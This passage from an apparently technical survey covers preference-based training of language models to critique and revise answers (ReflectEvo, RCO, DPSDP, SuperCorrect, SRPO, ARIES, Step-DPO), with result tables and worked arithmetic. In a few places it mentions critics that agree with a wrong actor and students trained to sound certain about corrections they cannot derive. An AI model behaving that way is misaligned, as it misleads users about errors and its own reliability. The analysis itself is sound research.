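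In an outcome pair, the chosen reflection came before a correct revision and the rejected one before a wrong revision. In a judge pair, both reflections came before correct revisions. GPT-4o saw the question, the correct answer, the failed attempt and the two reflections, and had to pick one, with no ties allowed. Because the judge pairs contain no reflections that failed, the experiment compares outcome labels with GPT-4o's preferences among reflections that succeeded.

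The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy (%) on 500 test questions per benchmark. MBPP consists of short programming problems, and the BIG-bench questions come from 14 reasoning and comprehension tasks. Except in the first two rows, the model made a second attempt whenever the oracle verifier found the first one wrong.

| Method | LogiQA | MATH | MBPP | BIG-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 30.2 | 14.4 | 28.4 | 38.2 |
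| SFT on correct answers, one attempt | 46.6 | 10.0 | 31.2 | 61.6 |
| Plain retry | 38.8 | 15.0 | 44.0 | 52.4 |
| Prompted reflection | 36.2 | 16.0 | 45.8 | 51.0 |
| One-stage SFT on reflection and revision | 43.8 | 23.6 | 29.6 | 71.2 |
| Two-stage SFT on reflection, then revision | 49.4 | 14.5 | 42.4 | 45.4 |
| DPO on outcome pairs | 41.8 | 15.2 | 48.8 | 63.0 |
| DPO on judge pairs | 39.2 | 14.8 | 47.4 | 59.6 |

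Outcome pairs did better than judge pairs on all four benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.4 points. They also did better on all three benchmarks with Mistral, but with Gemma the judge pairs were level or ahead by at most 0.8 points. The outcome sets were also about twice as large as the judge sets, and the 2.6-point difference on LogiQA is only 13 questions, so these results are mild evidence for outcome labels.

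A plain retry is a better baseline for judging whether either kind of label helps. Training on outcome pairs improved on the retry by 3.0 points on LogiQA, 0.2 on MATH, 4.8 on MBPP and 10.6 on BIG-bench, but for Gemma it did slightly worse than the retry on every benchmark. SFT gave Llama its best scores on three benchmarks, but the SFT results were erratic. The one-stage version scored 14 points below the retry on MBPP, and the two-stage version scored 7 points below it on BIG-bench. SFT also trained the models to write revisions, while DPO trained only the reflections, so the table does not isolate the effect of the labels or of the loss.

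On LogiQA, training directly on the answers reached 46.6% in one attempt without an oracle, which is more than either DPO version reached with a second attempt. It failed badly on MATH, where the model had learned to answer without working through the problem.

### What guessing would score on LogiQA

Each LogiQA question has four options, and the reflection prompt tells the model that its first answer was wrong. A model that then picked at random among the other three options would repair a third of its errors and score

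30.2 + 69.8/3 ≈ 53.5%

Every version of Llama-3-8B in the table scored less than this. The plain retry fixed 12% of the wrong answers, judge pairs 13%, outcome pairs 17% and two-stage SFT 28%, while guessing would fix 33%. Some wrong first answers may not have named a valid option, which would leave four options to guess from. Even if that were true of all of them, guessing would score 47.7%, still well above both DPO versions.

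Guessing at random among the options other than the rejected answer would have done better than DPO training here, so the rise from 30.2% to 41.8% is poor evidence that the model learned to diagnose its errors. However, a repair rate below chance does not prove that the reflections were worthless, because a model that misreads a question may repeat its answer or choose another option that fits the same misreading.

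Guessing almost never gives a correct answer on the other two main benchmarks, since a MATH answer can be any number or expression and an MBPP answer is a program. After training on outcome pairs, the model solved one more MATH problem in 500 than it did with a plain retry, and 24 more MBPP problems. The MBPP result is stronger evidence that the training had some effect.

Li and colleagues also tested on LogiQA with the untrained model's own verdict in place of the oracle. DPO on outcome pairs still scored higher than DPO on judge pairs, at 40.6% against 37.8%. They do not report a plain retry under the same verdicts, so it is unknown how much training contributed. Two-stage SFT scored slightly higher without the oracle than with it. This must be due to chance or a difference in set-up, since with the same reviser a fallible judge cannot, on average, do better than an oracle.

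### How often one revision gives the wrong label

An outcome label usually rests on a single revision, whose success depends on luck as well as on the critique. Suppose critique A leads to a correct revision 60% of the time and critique B 40% of the time. A trainer samples one revision after each and keeps the pair only if the outcomes differ. A succeeds and B fails with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the reverse happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The trainer therefore mislabels 0.16/0.52, or about 31%, of the kept pairs.

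For success rates p and q, with p the larger, the share of reversed labels is

q(1 − p) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

When one critique succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%, about 1% of labels are reversed, marking the worse critique as better. Labels are much less reliable when both critiques rarely work, as in ReflectEvo. With success rates of 15% and 10%, 39% of labels are reversed. Two equally good critiques that each succeed 14% of the time will have different outcomes in 24% of cases, and the label on such a pair is random.

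Noise in the outcomes need not bias the training. If critiques A and B succeed with probabilities p and q, the probability that A wins, given that their outcomes differ, is σ(log[p/(1 − p)] − log[q/(1 − q)]). This is the Bradley–Terry form, with each critique's reward equal to its log-odds of success. With unlimited independent pairs and a policy able to represent these rewards, DPO would therefore learn to rank critiques by how often they succeed.

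Real training sets are finite, and their pairs are not independent. On LogiQA, ReflectEvo had about six outcome pairs for every successful reflection. Each reflection had only one revision, so a bad reflection followed by a lucky revision would be the chosen text in every outcome pair that contained it.

Sampling more revisions reduces the error. With five revisions per critique and the same rates of 60% and 40%, the worse critique wins about 21% of the comparisons that are not ties. With twenty revisions it wins about 8%. A trainer can also keep only the pairs whose success counts differ by at least three out of five. This lowers the share of wrong labels to about 7% but discards more than four-fifths of the pairs.

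### Critique utility

Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO), which Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, scores each critique by its average effect. The method trains a critic model, while a separate model, the actor, writes the first attempt y₀ and the revisions. The *critique utility* of a critique c is

U(c) = P(y is preferred to y₀), where y is a revision written after c

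To estimate a critique's utility, the critic writes four critiques of each first attempt, and the actor writes five revisions after each critique. Another model, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, compares every revision with the first attempt twice, once in each order. The revision scores 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss in each comparison, and the critique's utility is the average of its ten scores. Training each critic used 8,000 first attempts from dialogue, summarisation, question answering, mathematics and code, and therefore 320,000 comparisons.

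Since this gives every critique a number, Yu and colleagues did not need to reduce it to a preference. They took the equation that links the best policy to the reward, divided it by β, and put utility in the place of the reward and the policy in training in the place of π\*. The loss is half the squared difference between the two sides:

loss = ½ · (log[π_θ(c | x) / π_ref(c | x)] + log Z(x) − U(c)/β)²

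Z equals the average of exp(U(c)/β) over critiques from the reference model, so the four sampled critiques give an estimate of it.

Suppose β = 0.5 and the four critiques have utilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The estimate of log Z is then about 1.29. The target log-ratios are 0.51 for the best critique, −0.09 for the middle two and −0.69 for the worst. The policy should become about 1.7 times as likely as the reference model to write the best critique and half as likely to write the worst. DPO would use only the fact that one critique beat another, and its loss would keep falling as the gap between their log-ratios widened. The squared loss sets a definite target for each critique and penalises overshooting it as much as falling short by the same amount.

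The baseline was DPO on directly judged critiques. The same Qwen model chose the better critique in each pair, and the researchers trained the same critics on those choices. They tested the critics on 2,500 new prompts. For each critique, GPT-4 compared one revision with the first attempt. The table shows the resulting utility, multiplied by 100.

| Critic model | Untrained | DPO on judged critiques | RCO |
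|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 70.8 | 72.3 | 81.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 |
| Auto-J-13B | 69.7 | 74.2 | 78.8 |
| UltraCM-13B | 63.6 | 73.8 | 78.8 |

Training on directly judged critiques improved Auto-J and UltraCM, which other groups had already trained as critics, but it did little for the Llama-2 models and made Llama-3-8B worse. RCO improved all five models. A model's preferences served as both the training signal and the test, so results on problems with known answers are more convincing. When Llama-3-8B wrote the critiques, 58.1% of the revised GSM8K answers were correct before training, 60.8% after DPO on judged critiques and 71.0% after RCO. On MATH, the figures were 25.4%, 21.9% and 32.3%.

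The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the criterion, because the two methods also differ in their loss and in the amount of judging behind each label. Yu and colleagues partly addressed this by cutting RCO to two critiques per attempt and one revision per critique. Performance fell slightly but stayed well above that of the directly judged version. Most of the alternative judges, including the untrained critic itself, gave utilities between 82 and 84 for Llama-3-8B, and only the least accurate judge did clearly worse.

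Human evaluation gave the best evidence that readers can like a critique that does little to improve the answer. Evaluators compared critiques of 200 responses, then compared the revisions. RCO's critiques beat those from the untrained Llama-3-8B by 31 percentage points (wins minus losses), but beat those from the model trained on direct judgements of critiques by only 8.5. Revisions based on RCO's critiques led by 22.5 points over those based on the untrained model's critiques, and by 20.5 over those based on the directly judged model's. Direct judging had therefore made the critiques much more attractive to readers but hardly improved the revisions. Yu and colleagues describe the directly judged model's critiques as thorough but vague, and sometimes wrong about what they criticised.

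A critique's utility depends on the model that writes the revisions, since a critique that helps one reviser may worsen another's revisions. Scoring by utility also rewards critiques that supply the solution. "The answer is 69" identifies no error in the pencil problem, but a reviser that accepts it will produce a better answer every time. A critic trained for utility may therefore learn partly to solve problems itself. This is acceptable if the user wants the right answer, but less so if they want to know what was wrong with the first one.

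### The value of a critique when the answer is known

When a program can check answers, a critique can be scored by the share of its revisions that are correct. *Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection* (Yuan and Xie, 2025) defines the value of a critique as the probability that the revision after it is correct. Its method, Direct Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (DPSDP), trains a separate actor and critic across three steps: the first attempt, the critique and the revision.

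In the ideal version, training works backwards, first improving the revisions, then valuing each critique by how well the improved actor revises after it, and finally improving the first attempts. At each step, the method samples two texts from the reference model in the same context and trains the policy so that the difference in their implicit rewards matches the difference in their values. If two critiques had values of 0.6 and 0.4, the target preference for the better one would be σ(0.2), or about 55%, so a small advantage would have only a small effect.

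Yuan and Xie prove that the expected number of correct answers under this policy falls short of the best policy's by at most a constant times

H · √(C_S · C_A · ε)

H is the number of steps. C_S measures how much more often the best policy reaches some situation than the reference model does, and C_A is the largest factor by which any allowed policy raises the probability of a text. ε is the average squared error in the learned differences in value. Reducing ε to a quarter of its value halves the bound.

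The theorem assumes that both ratios are finite and that ε is small on texts from the reference model. The bound is weak when the reference model almost never finds the real error, because C_A is then very large. Razin and colleagues found the same limitation with Hamiltonian cycles.

The practical version of DPSDP is simpler than the one in the proof. For each situation, the reference model writes eight candidate texts, and the method takes at most one pair from them. A critique gets a positive value if the reference actor's revision is correct and zero otherwise. Training then uses an ordinary DPO loss instead of graded targets. The practical version therefore depends on outcome labels and is affected by their noise. A variant closer to the theory, which valued critiques with an already improved actor, did no better in a smaller experiment.

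After training, the models can critique and revise any number of times, because each is given only the latest answer. Without an oracle at test time, the version built on Ministral-8B scored 58.2% on MATH 500 with its first answer and 63.2% with a majority vote over that answer and four successive revisions.

Voting can improve accuracy by itself, so Yuan and Xie also took a majority vote over five independent first answers. The table compares the two votes.

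| Model and test | First answer | Vote over five independent answers | Vote over first answer and four revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, MATH 500 | 58.2 | 59.2 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1, MATH 500 | 55.8 | 55.2 | 58.4 |
| Ministral, GSM8K | 87.8 | 88.9 | 89.1 |
| Llama-3.1, GSM8K | 87.5 | 88.2 | 88.4 |

On MATH 500, critique and revision scored four points higher than voting for Ministral and three points higher for Llama. On the easier GSM8K, the gain was only 0.2 points. The voting control used the same number of answers but less computation, since the revisions also required four critiques. The voting rule may also favour the revisions. A question counted as solved only if at least three of the five answers were correct, so two correct answers were not enough even if the three wrong ones all differed. Independent samples are more likely to scatter in this way than revisions of one another.

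Yuan and Xie also report how many answers changed, and these figures suggest that the vote was unnecessary. The first revision changed the answers to 7.8% of all problems from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong, which brought accuracy to 62.0%. It corrected 19% of the wrong answers and spoiled 7% of the right ones. The next three revisions added 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 percentage points, so the fifth answer alone would score 63.2%, the same as the vote. The first revision supplied three-quarters of the total gain.

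Comparison with a simpler critic gives some idea of how much the wording of the critiques mattered. The simpler critic estimated whether the answer was correct and sent the actor one of two fixed messages, saying that the solution appeared correct or that it contained an error. With an actor trained for such messages, accuracy on MATH 500 rose from 59.2% to 62.0%, only 1.2 points below the result with full critiques. On GSM8K, the fixed messages did better than full critiques, at 90.4% against 89.1%. Full critiques had a clearer advantage in the share of MATH 500 problems with at least one correct answer among the five, at 70.0% against 64.2%.

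The system also depended on stronger models. Before DPSDP, the researchers fine-tuned the actor and critic on critiques and revisions written by much larger models. Without this stage, the vote was correct on only 53.8% of MATH 500 problems, compared with 52.6% for the first answer.

### When the chosen critique comes from a teacher

A trainer can avoid sampling and judging by assuming that a stronger model's critique is always better. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2024) used this rule in *SuperCorrect* to train 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics. They fine-tuned each student model on a teacher model's detailed solutions. Then they collected the student's wrong solutions and had the teacher, a model such as o1-mini, find the first wrong step, explain the error and correct it. The student wrote its own explanation and correction from the same prompt. Each DPO pair used the teacher's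 text as the chosen response and the student's as the rejected one.

The teacher's text also had a large advantage because the teacher, unlike the student, saw the correct solution. Another model checked the teacher's corrections against that solution and sent faulty ones back to the teacher, up to three times. With o1-mini as teacher, this raised the share of accurate corrections on MATH from 98.2% to 99.6%.

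The labels are probably right in most cases. Before the DPO stage, the students correctly repaired only 7% to 12% of a sample of errors, so few of the rejected texts can have been as good as the teacher's. However, the students may partly learn from these pairs to copy the teacher's style, as with the teacher-written judgements in *FairJudge*.

Giving the teacher the solution causes a separate problem. A teacher that knows the answer can write "this step should give 84" without showing how to spot the error. The student has no solution at test time, so training it on such critiques may teach it to sound certain about corrections it cannot derive. The published ablations include neither a teacher that works without the solution nor a student that has it, so they cannot separate these effects.

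DPO nonetheless raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH from 62.4% after fine-tuning to 70.2%, compared with 63.1% when the fine-tuned model used Reflexion, a prompting method for self-correction. The model also located 67% of errors, up from 43%, and corrected 46%, up from 12%. The other two students gained less accuracy, 2.8 and 3.7 points. Yang and colleagues measured location and correction by having o1-preview compare the student's text with o1-mini's, so a student that had learned to resemble its teacher may have had some advantage on these two measures, a problem that does not affect accuracy on MATH.

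ReflectEvo includes a smaller test of whether it matters who writes the critiques. When GPT-4o wrote the reflections for LogiQA, Llama-3-8B's score rose from 41.8% to 48.8% with outcome pairs and from 39.2% to 48.0% with judge pairs. But the untrained model already scored 46.2% with GPT-4o's reflections, and the score with two-stage SFT fell from 49.4% to 41.2%. The quality of the critiques seems to have mattered more than the criterion for choosing between them.

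### Pairs that differ too little

When trainers sample both critiques from one model instead of using a teacher, the two may be nearly the same. Zhao and Li (2025), in *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)*, argue that such pairs share errors and style and so give DPO a weak signal. They point out that the average difference in log-probability between two samples from the same distribution is zero.

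Two similar critiques give DPO a weak training signal because their gradients are similar and the loss subtracts one from the other. The margin in implicit reward doesn't explain the weakness, since DPO measures each text against the reference model and the margin is therefore zero for every pair at the start of training. If two critiques both miss a multiplication error and differ only in their remarks about layout, the update will mostly concern layout.

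Zhao and Li's remedy is to give the model a hint for one of the two texts. The model first answers a question, and a stronger model compares the answer with a reference answer and writes a short hint about the main error. The original model then answers again with the hint in its context. The hinted answer becomes the chosen text and the first answer the rejected one, and the preference loss scores both without the hint. A further term in the loss pulls the model's ordinary behaviour towards its hinted behaviour. Zhao and Li tested this on image descriptions, using models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and 4,000 training examples. They found that the two texts in a hinted pair differed more than those in an ordinary self-generated pair.

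Zhao and Li did not test critiques, though their method could easily be applied to them. A critic could receive the hint "check the multiplication", write a better critique, and then train on that critique without the hint. Zhao and Li describe the method as strictly on-policy, meaning that all the training texts come from the current policy. This is true only in that the same network wrote both texts. A text written with a hint comes from a different distribution and may be improbable without the hint. The hint also adds information from the reference answer, which is a milder form of the teacher's advantage in SuperCorrect.

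*ACC-Collab* (Estornell, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used similar guidance for actual critiques and checked whether it helped. An actor and a critic discuss a question over several rounds. At each round, the method generates an ordinary response and two guided ones, with prompts that name either the correct answer or a wrong one as the target. It then simulates a further round several times from each response and records how often the actor ends up correct.

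A guided response becomes the chosen text only if it raises this success rate by at least a set threshold over the ordinary response. The ordinary response becomes the chosen text if guidance towards a wrong answer lowers the rate by at least that threshold. The method discards all other pairs, which leaves fewer pairs with weak contrast or noisy labels. It does not stop a guided critique from giving away the answer.

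Estornell and colleagues tested the critic separately by pairing a trained critic with an untrained actor. With Llama-3-8B on BoolQ, this pair scored 83.4%, compared with 81.1% for a discussion among untrained models. A trained actor with an untrained critic scored 86.7%, and two trained models scored 88.7%. On ARC, a multiple-choice reasoning test, the trained critic with an untrained actor scored 86.6%, slightly below the 87.4% for untrained models. They found that untrained critics tended to agree with the actor even when it was wrong, and that trained critics disagreed more often and in more detail.

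## Training the revision: whole answers and single steps

A model can also learn to revise from preference pairs that contain no critique. Developers already have large collections of such pairs for ordinary answers. If the rejected answer is placed in the context after the question, the chosen answer becomes an example of a revision. In the pencil problem, the context would hold the question and the solution ending in 59, and the chosen text would be a solution ending in 69.

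The simplest way to use such examples is SFT on the chosen answer. In *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization*, Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) warn that a model trained this way may learn to produce the chosen answer from the question alone and ignore the first attempt. Their method, SRPO, trains on the comparison between the two answers instead.

### How SRPO expresses a preference through a revision

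SRPO has two policies. The answering policy π writes a first attempt y at a question x. The revising policy π† then writes a revision y′ with y in its context. Let p(y′ ≻ y | x) be the probability that a person prefers y′ to y. The objective is

min over π, max over π†, of the average of p(y′ ≻ y | x) − β · KL(π† ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Training pushes the revising policy towards revisions that people prefer to the first attempt, and the answering policy towards first attempts that even the best reviser can hardly improve. The two KL terms keep each policy near its reference model.

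For a given first attempt, the best revising policy has the same form as the solution behind DPO, with the preference probability in the place of the reward:

π†\*(y′ | y, x) = π_ref(y′ | y, x) · exp(p(y′ ≻ y | x)/β) / Z(y, x)

One possible revision is to copy out y unchanged. A text ties with itself, so its preference probability is ½. Taking logarithms for y′ and for the unchanged copy, and subtracting, removes Z and gives the key equation:

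p(y′ ≻ y | x) = ½ + β · {log[π†\*(y′ | y, x) / π_ref(y′ | y, x)] − log[π†\*(y | y, x) / π_ref(y | y, x)]}

The probability that people prefer a revision therefore depends on how much more the best reviser has raised the probability of that revision than the probability of copying.

DPO needs the Bradley–Terry model because it has to convert preferences into a separate reward for each text. SRPO uses the preference probability itself as the reward, so it can handle preferences that don't fit Bradley–Terry. Choi and colleagues give an example of such preferences among three answers: A beats B 99% of the time, C beats A 70% of the time, and C beats B 75% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two figures imply that C beats B more than 99% of the time, so no set of rewards fits all three figures.

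They trained on this example with SRPO, DPO and identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss. When the three answers were equally common in the data, every method favoured C. When B made up 70% of the data, DPO and IPO favoured A, while SRPO still favoured C. IPO scores an answer by its average chance of beating the answers in the data. With equal shares, this average is 65% for C and 60% for A. With B at 70%, it is 71% for C and 81% for A, because A beats B so reliably. SRPO's ideal solution does not depend on these shares, but a real network may be unable to satisfy the key equation for every pair. The mix of comparisons could then affect the result, as it does in Gopalan and colleagues' counterexample for DPO.

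### What the pairs teach a reviser

A label records only which answer won, so SRPO replaces the probability of winning with 1 or 0 and penalises the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. Each pair enters this loss twice. With the rejected answer in the context, the log-ratio of the chosen answer should exceed that of copying the rejected one by 1/(2β), which is 5 when β = 0.1. With the chosen answer in the context, the log-ratio of copying it should exceed that of the rejected answer by the same amount. Each pair thus teaches the model to repair poor answers (a high repair rate) and to leave good ones alone (a low damage rate).

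A further loss links the two policies. The best answering policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by π†\*(y | y, x) / π_ref(y | y, x), so it favours answers that the best reviser would leave unchanged. In practice, one network plays both roles, with a different prompt for each. In the experiments, the revision loss alone almost matched the best results, but the linking loss alone did not.

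The pairs do not teach the model to find a fault. People wrote or sampled the two answers independently, so the chosen answer may solve the problem by a different method and share no sentences with the rejected one. The model may also still partly ignore the first attempt, because if preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the ranking of possible revisions does not depend on that attempt, and a policy that simply writes good answers can satisfy much of the loss.

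### SRPO on summaries and chat

Choi and colleagues trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters on 93,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the model's summaries with human-written ones. On new Reddit posts, SRPO's win rate was highest after the fourth revision, while revising did not improve the DPO and IPO models' summaries. On news articles, which the training data did not include, SRPO won 90% of comparisons after five revisions, 15 percentage points more than DPO.

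These are raw win rates, and revision may have raised them partly by adding detail. In one published example, the model first wrote that a Welsh minister had rejected a petition about removing items from graves. Its first revision added a quotation giving the minister's reason, and its next four revisions repeated that text unchanged.

The gains were smaller and shorter-lived on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult chat requests. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of Meta's chat version of the model. SRPO reached its best win rate, 56%, after one revision. Further revisions lowered the win rates of all the models.

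SRPO's first attempts beat DPO's in 54% of direct comparisons, which is within sampling error of an even split on 500 requests. After each model revised its answer once, SRPO won 67.5%. The wider margin could come from SRPO's answers improving, DPO's getting worse, or both.

Cohere, where Choi and colleagues worked, also used SRPO in training a much larger model, a 111-billion-parameter system for business use described in *Command A* (2025). The company compared SRPO with DPO, IPO and an older preference loss called SLiC for training the model to follow instructions. It found that SRPO did best across its evaluation tasks and used it for the Instruct model from which later training began. The paper gives no scores for this comparison. The result is also weak evidence about revision, because SRPO trains first attempts too, and Cohere then put the model through several more stages of fine-tuning,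 reinforcement learning and merging.

### ARIES and the loop of revising and retraining

Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *ARIES*, use the same revision loss to produce new training data. They started from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. In the SFT stage, the model learned to write the chosen answer both from the question alone and from the question, the rejected answer and a fixed instruction to refine it. The preference stage then used the combined loss

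loss = (1 − α) · DPO loss + α · revision loss

The DPO part trains direct answers, and α sets the balance between it and the revision loss. The revision loss is SRPO's squared loss with the refinement instruction added to the context. The instruction lets the model improve the existing answer or discard it and start again.

After a first round of training on 30,000 UltraFeedback pairs, Zeng and colleagues had the model answer 5,000 new questions and revise each answer three times. They tried two ways of making preference pairs from the four resulting texts. One always took the last revision as chosen and the first attempt as rejected. The other used a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model to pick the best and worst of the four. They then trained the model on the new pairs and repeated the process with 10,000 more questions.

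The table compares direct answers with answers after three revisions. Iterative DPO is a baseline that sampled its answers independently and used the same reward model to choose among them. The AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard figures are win rates (%), and the GSM8K and MATH figures are accuracies (%).

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
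| DPO, first round | 17.9 → 18.3 | 16.7 → 12.6 | 16.5 → 12.6 | 66.3 → 66.6 | 35.1 → 34.6 |
| Iterative DPO, final round | 34.1 → 34.5 | 33.5 → 27.8 | 29.6 → 23.7 | 68.4 → 67.2 | 36.7 → 36.3 |
| ARIES, SFT only | 15.9 → 20.0 | 15.5 → 18.6 | 16.5 → 18.0 | 64.3 → 70.9 | 32.8 → 45.5 |
| ARIES, first round | 19.1 → 28.8 | 18.6 → 27.1 | 17.4 → 23.5 | 68.3 → 72.2 | 38.3 → 42.4 |
| ARIES, final round with fixed rule | 28.4 → 41.3 | 29.7 → 39.5 | 24.9 → 32.0 | 69.1 → 71.2 | 39.5 → 43.9 |
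| ARIES, final round with reward model | 45.0 → 62.3 | 46.8 → 63.3 | 38.0 → 50.3 | 71.9 → 73.6 | 48.7 → 50.1 |

When models trained with DPO alone were asked to refine their chat answers, their raw win rates and Arena-Hard scores fell. Their length-controlled win rates hardly changed, so the drop may reflect shorter answers more than worse ones. The best ARIES model's length-controlled win rate rose from 45.0% to 62.3%. It had to write four answers to reach that score, so a revised answer took roughly four times as much computation to generate as a direct one.

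The reward model accounts for much of the progress in direct answers, which reached 45.0% with it and 28.4% with the fixed rule. Even with the fixed rule, which used no outside judgement of the new answers, revision added 13 points to the model's score. In ablations with the reward model, dropping the DPO part of the loss lowered the score by 6.7 points for direct answers and 7.4 for revised ones. Collecting the new pairs from independent samples, without revision, also gave weaker models.

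### Better chat answers, smaller gains in mathematics

Over the course of training, the benefit of revision grew in chat but shrank in mathematics. After the SFT stage, revision added 4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 13 on MATH. In the final model with the reward model, it added 17 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.4 on MATH, or about 14 problems out of the 1,024 tested. On GSM8K, the gain fell from 6.6 points to 1.7.

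Accuracy before revision improved considerably over the same stages, so there were fewer errors left to fix. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the first round of preference training lowered the accuracy of revised MATH answers from 45.5% to 42.4%. Poor first attempts may also have contributed to the large early gain. A plain SFT model not trained to revise improved from 18.2% to 29.5% on MATH when asked to refine its answers, although refining made its chat answers worse. Zeng and colleagues attribute the small late gains to a lack of training on mathematics.

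Chat win rates are therefore a poor guide to whether a model can correct its reasoning. With revision, this 8-billion-parameter model scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 than the 57.5% listed for GPT-4o. On MATH it reached 50.1%, while Cohere lists GPT-4o at 68.5%. The MATH scores come from different test set-ups, but the gap is wide enough that an AI judge's preference for the smaller model's chat answers is weak evidence of its mathematical ability.

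### Self-reflection without a critique or a revision

Another method, *InSPO* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2025), trains on each answer with the other in the context, but does not produce a model that revises. Li, Lan and Qi call the method "intrinsic self-reflection", although the model never writes a reflection. Their version of DPO uses the log-ratio log[π(y_w | x, y_l) / π_ref(y_w | x)] for the chosen answer y_w and log[π(y_l | x, y_w) / π_ref(y_l | x)] for the rejected answer y_l. Because the two answers have different contexts, the normalising constants would not ordinarily cancel, so InSPO assumes a model of human choice that already contains them.

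In use, the trained model answers once, from the question alone. Comparing answers during training is meant to improve this single answer. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method had a win rate of 35.3% on Arena-Hard, up from 32.6% with DPO, and matched DPO's length-controlled win rate of 40.3% on AlpacaEval 2. Averaging the new loss with ordinary DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 rate to 44.1%, perhaps because ordinary DPO also trains the model to answer without seeing another answer. Both benchmarks measure the quality of chat answers, so these results are not evidence that a model can find or fix its errors.

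### Pairing the next step after an error

Whole-answer pairs suit chat, where an answer may be worse in many small ways. In mathematics, one wrong step can spoil an otherwise sound solution. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes an earlier method for mathematical reasoning, Step-DPO, which applies the preference to that step alone. The context contains the question and the correct steps so far, the chosen text is a correct next step, and the rejected text is the first incorrect one. For the pencil problem, the chosen step would be "7 × 12 = 84" and the rejected step "7 × 12 = 74". The subtraction after the error no longer affects the update.

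Step-DPO makes the error less likely, but it never shows the model what to do after making one. Self-Fix Step-DPO, introduced in *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), adds a second stage for this. Its first stage is Step-DPO, trained on 10,000 pairs from GSM8K and MATH. In the second stage, the context already ends with the wrong step, and the pair concerns what follows:

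- The chosen text is a phrase that signals an error, followed by the correct version of the step.
- The rejected text is the next step of the original faulty solution, which carries on from the error.

After "7 × 12 = 74", the chosen continuation might be "Wait, this doesn't seem right", followed by "7 × 12 = 84". The rejected continuation would be "74 − 15 = 59", which uses the wrong product. The loss is ordinary DPO.

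The researchers built the second set from the first by moving each rejected step into the context. This gave 8,416 pairs without new text from a stronger model. A variant called SFS-DPO-R adds GPT-4o's explanation of the error between the signal phrase and the corrected step, so the chosen text contains both a critique and a revision. The paper calls both stages reinforcement learning, but neither samples new texts from the model during training.

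### Results on seven models

The table gives accuracy (%) for the version without GPT-4o's explanations. Each model wrote one solution per problem, so it made any corrections within that solution, without an oracle verifier.

| Model | MATH, untrained | MATH, Step-DPO | MATH, Self-Fix | GSM8K, untrained | GSM8K, Step-DPO | GSM8K, Self-Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B-SFT | 51.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 86.8 | 86.7 | 87.6 |
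| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 53.9 | 55.3 | 55.6 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 55.7 | 57.1 | 58.6 | 85.0 | 86.2 | 86.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 95.2 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 73.4 | 73.5 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 93.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50.4 | 51.8 | 51.0 | 86.2 | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 78.8 | 79.3 | 79.2 | 93.8 | 94.1 | 94.5 |
| Average | 63.9 | 64.8 | 65.0 | 89.6 | 89.9 | 90.3 |

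Self-Fix Step-DPO raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points on MATH and 0.7 on GSM8K. The Step-DPO stage alone accounted for 0.9 points of the gain on MATH. Training on corrections added about 0.2 points on MATH and 0.4 on GSM8K. The advantage of Self-Fix Step-DPO over Step-DPO was statistically significant in six of the 14 comparisons, by a one-sided test.

GPT-4o's explanations brought the average gains over the untrained models to 1.4 and 0.9 points. These gains are small for critiques from a much stronger model, but the averages for both versions include problems that the model would have solved anyway, along with the few that a correction could change.

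Correction training helped more on OCW, a set of 272 university science problems from outside the training data. It added an average of 2.5 points to Step-DPO, with results ranging from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 8.1. One point on this set is fewer than three problems. On 385 Chinese university-entrance problems, correction training added an average of 0.8 points.

The researchers also compared the method with two earlier ways of training self-correction, LEMMA and S²R, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models trained with these earlier methods corrected themselves more often but scored 48.5% and 48.7% on MATH, below the original model's 50.4%.

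### Why the first stage matters

The clearest result comes from an ablation on the two Qwen2 models. With the correction stage alone, both scored 53.1% on MATH, lower than before this training, when the SFT version scored 53.9% and the Instruct version 55.7%. (The paper says removing the Step-DPO stage lowered the Instruct model's score by 4.1 points, but its accuracies imply 5.5. Either drop would leave the model below its original score.) Training the Instruct model on both kinds of pair at once gave 56.9%, which was better than the correction stage alone but worse than the 58.6% from training in sequence.

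The way the pairs are built suggests a reason. In the correction stage, only the chosen text contains a fix. No pair compares a right fix with a wrong one, so the model can learn to stop and try again without getting better at choosing the new step. Step-DPO trains that choice directly. The paper gives a similar explanation, that weak reasoning about single steps makes the correction signal noisy.

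### A worked trace

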